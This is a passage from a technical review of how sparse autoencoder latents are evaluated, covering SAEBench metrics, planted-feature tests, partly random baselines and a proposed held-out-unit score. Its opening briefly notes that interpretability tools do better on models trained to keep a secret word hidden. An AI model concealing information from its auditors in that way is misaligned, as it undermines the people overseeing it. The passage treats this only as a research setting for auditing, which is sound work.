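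The tools have done better on models that researchers trained to hide something. For instance, if a model has learned to keep a particular word secret, that word may be active inside the model even though it appears nowhere in the conversation, so someone reading only the text would have no reason to think of it. When the cause of a behaviour is in the prompt, an attentive reader can often find it without the tools.

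### Whether the latents or their readers fail

An observer with SAE latents can score low even when the latents are good. The SAE may have lost the relevant information, its descriptions may be wrong, or the observer may have misused good evidence.

Some of the failures come from the latents themselves. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, the AUC on unfamiliar harmful requests fell by 0.048. No description or reader was involved, so the reconstructions must have lost information that a linear probe could use. On familiar kinds of request, the AUC fell by only 0.0018, so an ordinary held-out test would barely have revealed the problem.

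*SynthSAEBench* shows a similar gap on artificial activations, where the correct features are known. Linear probes detected common features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. The SAE's latents were evidently imperfect, since correct latents would have matched the features exactly. In a real model, the concept researchers want may not be one of the model's own features. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" could be a mixture of many things, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no small set of latents for it.

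Descriptions of latents can introduce errors of their own. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A classifier could easily use this latent, but a language model relying on the description would probably ignore it. Concept classification and the two tests of behaviour can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same dictionary.

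Poor use of the tools by the reader is harder to rule out. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without any gain. Zhong and colleagues let a research agent try 78 ways of improving an observer for Pando over about 25 hours. The agent raised accuracy by one or two points over relevance patching, and its attempts to use SAE latents did not help. These searches make careless use of the tools a less likely explanation, but both used existing latents and mostly existing descriptions.

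Researchers could locate the problem by changing one part of the test at a time. In Pando, they could tell GPT-5.1 which fields the rule uses. If it still predicted poorly, better information about the fields would not be enough to fix its predictions. They could also train a classifier to predict whether the rule uses a given field from the latents' values alone, without the descriptions, and test it on models with new rules. If the classifier succeeded where GPT-5.1 failed, the latents would contain the information, and the problem would be in the descriptions or in how GPT-5.1 uses them.

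## How the metrics perform when the true features are known or the features are random

A metric for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents is useful only if better latents get higher scores. Researchers can test this by building artificial activations from features they chose and checking whether the SAEs that recover those features best also score best. They can also score dictionaries that are partly or wholly random, which should score poorly. Several common metrics have failed one of these checks, and a held-out-unit score would have to pass both.

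### SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, brought together eight metrics that cover four abilities.

| Ability | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered at a given sparsity |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability score |
| Detecting concepts | Sparse probing; absorption |
| Separating concepts | RAVEL; unlearning; spurious correlation removal (SCR); targeted probe perturbation (TPP) |

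In a comparison of more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained on two language models, better reconstruction did not reliably bring better scores on other metrics. The clearest example was the Matryoshka SAE. Its training loss requires the first few thousand latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages those latents to represent general concepts. With about 65,000 latents, of which 40 to 200 were active, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations less accurately than several other types but scored best on five of the eight metrics. Enlarging the dictionary generally improved reconstruction and interpretability, but it made most types of SAE worse at avoiding absorption and at SCR.

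These results show that the metrics disagree. To conclude that reconstruction error is the misleading one, we also need evidence that the other metrics measure something better, and Karvonen and colleagues had no true features to check them against.

### SCR and TPP

Two of the metrics were new, and both measure what happens when researchers set a few latents to zero. SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. For example, researchers train it to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it can succeed by detecting gender. They then set to zero the $N$ latents most strongly associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of people:

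$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy after, and $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained properly on profession. If these are 0.65, 0.77 and 0.95, the ablation closes 0.12 of the 0.30 gap, so the score is 0.4.

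TPP uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as dentist, architect and accountant. For each class $i$, researchers set to zero the $N$ latents that contribute most to its classifier. If $D_{ij}$ is the resulting drop in the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, then

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \ne j}\, D_{ij}$$

If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 5, that class contributes 0.15. Both scores are higher for a dictionary that represents each concept with a few latents of its own.

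### Planted features

In a May 2026 audit, Chanin tested SAEBench's metrics on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 known features. About two-thirds of these features form trees. A feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and features with the same parent can't be active together. A few features are common and most are rare.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each had 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because SAEs for language models probably have too few latents as well. To measure each SAE's true quality, Chanin paired each latent with a different true feature and averaged the cosine similarities of their directions. For reference, Chanin built a perfect dictionary with the directions of the 4,096 most common features and their exact activity.

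This test leaves out automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real text. Each sparse probing task was to predict whether a single feature was active, or a combination such as "feature 12 and feature 123, or else feature 1,037". The combinations imitate human concepts that don't match any single feature of the model. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and true quality across the 35 SAEs, for features common enough for the SAEs to learn.

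| Metric | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents ablated) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents ablated) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing did best, although it stopped distinguishing SAEs once they were fairly good. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99 per cent accuracy for nearly every SAE, even though the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

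Even with 10 latents ablated, where SCR correlated well with true quality, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because SCR ablates a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so ablating 10 would also remove latents that carry useful information. This would also help explain why the correlation turned negative when Chanin ablated hundreds of latents.

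TPP with 10 latents was unrelated to true quality on features the SAEs could represent. It correlated moderately (0.42) on rare features the SAEs had no room to represent, where a sound metric should have shown no correlation.

The correlations also depend on the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the features were active, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so the extremes are uncertain, but researchers cannot know which variant a real language model resembles.

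### Reconstruction on planted features

*SynthSAEBench* supports the Matryoshka result without relying on SCR or TPP. On its data too, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. Crowding the features into fewer dimensions improved these SAEs' reconstructions but made their latents less accurate, apparently because the SAEs were using accidental overlaps between feature directions to fit the activations.

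Korznikov and colleagues found an even larger gap between explained variance and feature recovery in a simpler test, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, which fixes the number for every input, recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

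When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features. The other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. By the compressed-sensing rule with $C = 2$, identifying 20 active features out of 3,200 would require about 200 dimensions, so this test packs unusually many features into its dimensions. TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that an SAE could still learn the directions.

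Korznikov and colleagues then trained the same four types of SAE on the *SynthSAEBench* data at two levels of sparsity. They emphasise that most types recovered features poorly despite high explained variance. But SAEs with higher explained variance also tended to recover features better, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across the eight SAEs. Reconstruction error can therefore be a good guide to feature recovery in some sets of SAEs but not others, and high explained variance does not show that an SAE has found the features.

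### Board games

The earlier paper *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used board games as a compromise between artificial data and language. It studied small transformers that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. Linear classifiers could still read the positions of the pieces from the transformers' activations, so researchers can list facts that a good SAE should represent, such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such facts.

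Their coverage score finds the latent that best detects each fact $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i}\, F_1(\text{latent } i,\; g)$$

$F_1$ is 1 if the latent is active exactly when the fact is true. A second score, board reconstruction, allows several latents to represent the same fact. The researchers find latents that are right at least 95 per cent of the time when they indicate a fact, then use them to rebuild the boards in 1,000 new games. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a post by the study's first author, these scores can show progress between training methods that existing metrics miss.

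Knowing the facts about a board does not establish which features the network uses. A transformer might represent common arrangements of pieces instead of single squares, and an SAE that recovered those arrangements correctly could get a low coverage score. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on what researchers expect to find. Zhang (2026) partly addresses this by fitting a decision tree to each latent, so that a latent can match a combination of facts. In the first layer of a model that plays Othello on a smaller board, 58.1 per cent of transcoder latents matched such a combination almost perfectly.

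### Noise, training and agreement between metrics

Even a valid metric may be too noisy to compare two SAEs. Chanin scored one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be reliable at the 95 per cent level.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
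|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP with 50 latents would need a difference nearly as large as the score itself. Sparse probing became much more precise with the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected than with SAEBench's original five.

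Chanin also followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Most metrics improved as expected, but TPP fell for all four SAEs when Chanin ablated 50 or more latents, although it rose with 10 or fewer. SCR with 10 latents also fell for two of the four. Researchers who relied on these scores could conclude that more training was making an SAE worse.

To measure how clearly each metric distinguished the four SAEs, Chanin divided the metric's spread between SAEs by its fluctuation between snapshots of the same SAE. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sparse probing on 113 datasets, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Reconstruction error is the most precise of these metrics, but the results with planted features show that it can rank SAEs in the wrong order.

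The metrics agreed with one another only when the SAEs were very different. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 across these four SAEs, which differed in type and sparsity, and 0.08 across four variants of a single design. Both figures are rough, because with only four SAEs in each group, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes a correlation by 0.2. Still, researchers who want to improve SAEs usually compare close variants, where the choice of metric may determine which one ranks best.

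### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues designed three baselines for real language models. Each keeps part of an SAE at or near its random starting values:

- In the frozen decoder baseline, the dictionary directions stay random and the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder baseline, the encoder's directions stay random, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
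- In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, every dictionary direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value must stay at or above 0.8.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from ordinary training. After 5 per cent of one run, an SAE already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, though most of its dictionary directions were still close to where they started.

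The table shows the average of three runs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents. Sparse probing uses one latent, and the causal editing scores are from RAVEL.

| | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
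| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an average automated interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. No baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric, but at least one came close on each of the three metrics other than reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. Across three layers in two language models, they made 30 comparisons between trained and partly random SAEs. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. With three runs per SAE, some real differences would not have reached significance. The results still show that a good score is weak evidence of good latents, because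 an SAE with a random component can achieve most of a trained SAE's score.

The causal editing scores are close together partly because an SAE that failed to train can score almost as well as a trained one. In the Llama-3-8B layer, one baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but it still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The metric is therefore of little use for judging the other SAEs in that layer.

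### How random the baselines were

One reply is that the baselines had learned a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that value, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of closely matching a given feature, but it can still partly match one.

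Tightening the limit weakens this reply. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a direction can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with such a feature. Variance explained fell to 0.691 at this limit, but sparse probing was still 0.637 and causal editing 0.681.

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn which inputs should activate each latent, and some metrics depend only on which inputs activate the latents. Chanin demonstrated this with two damaged versions of a published SAE. One kept the encoder but shuffled the dictionary directions among the latents. The other used random directions throughout, with a threshold chosen to keep the same sparsity.

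| Metric | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling did not change the scores for sparse probing or automated interpretability, because neither uses the decoder. The fully random SAE scored clearly worse than the original on both, so these metrics are sensitive to what the encoder has learned. But a researcher who compared the random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.744 only with guessing could easily mistake it for a modest success. SCR and TPP, which did badly on planted features, easily distinguished both damaged versions from the original.

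In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found latents about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. A later version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (ICLR 2026), limits this claim to "many settings". A random transformer still turns different words into different vectors, so an SAE can probably find latents for particular words. These latents would be easy to describe but would not reflect anything the network had learned.

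In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with more metrics. Automated interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained network than for the random one, but sparse probing and SCR scores were much higher. Some of the probing difference came from the networks, since classifiers on the original activations reached 94 per cent accuracy for the trained network and 84 per cent for the random one. TPP scores were higher for the random network, but they warn against reading much into this, because TPP measures changes in classifier accuracy and the two networks' classifiers started from different accuracies.

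### What a held-out-unit score would have to show

Nobody appears to have tested a held-out-unit score with known true features or with random features. The closest result comes from Dabholkar and Barak's simulations of brain recordings, where few-shot co-smoothing revealed extraneous latents that ordinary co-smoothing did not.

The *SynthSAEBench* data would suit such a test. By the compressed-sensing rule with $C = 2$, identifying 34 active features out of 16,384 takes about 420 coordinates, so the 576 that remain after withholding a quarter of the 768 should be enough. For a fair test, the perfect dictionary would have the true directions but would have to infer the features' activity from the visible coordinates alone. In Chanin's version, it receives the exact activity of every feature it contains, which reveals much about the hidden coordinates.

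That dictionary should then score at least as high as any trained SAE of the same size. Across trained SAEs, the score should track true quality at least as well as sparse probing does, and it should rise during training. The most informative comparisons would be where reconstruction error is a poor guide to quality. For instance, the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs that both explained 71 per cent of the variance recovered very different shares of the features. If a held-out score also rated them equal, it would add little information beyond reconstruction error.

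Because of the basis problem, a perfect dictionary could score the same as a badly mixed one if researchers fit a new linear decoder on ample data. Comparing the perfect dictionary with deliberate mixtures of its own latents would show whether a sparse or few-shot decoder separates their scores.

Random dictionaries might also predict held-out activity well. The frozen encoder baseline has tens of thousands of random latents, and a decoder fitted to that many nonlinear functions of the visible units can act as a flexible regression. A trained SAE would have to score clearly higher than this baseline on the same units and documents. Reconstruction error separated trained from partly random SAEs in all 30 of Korznikov and colleagues' comparisons, so a held-out score that did the same would only match reconstruction error on this test.

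Neither version of the held-out test would detect shuffled dictionary directions. One version fits a new decoder, which replaces the shuffled directions, and the other searches for the best combination of directions, which gives the same prediction in any order. Researchers would still need an intervention such as RAVEL to check that each latent has the right direction.

The experiment with planted features would take little computing power. Chanin trained all 35 artificial SAEs in under 20 hours on one GPU, and retraining them on 576 coordinates should take no longer.
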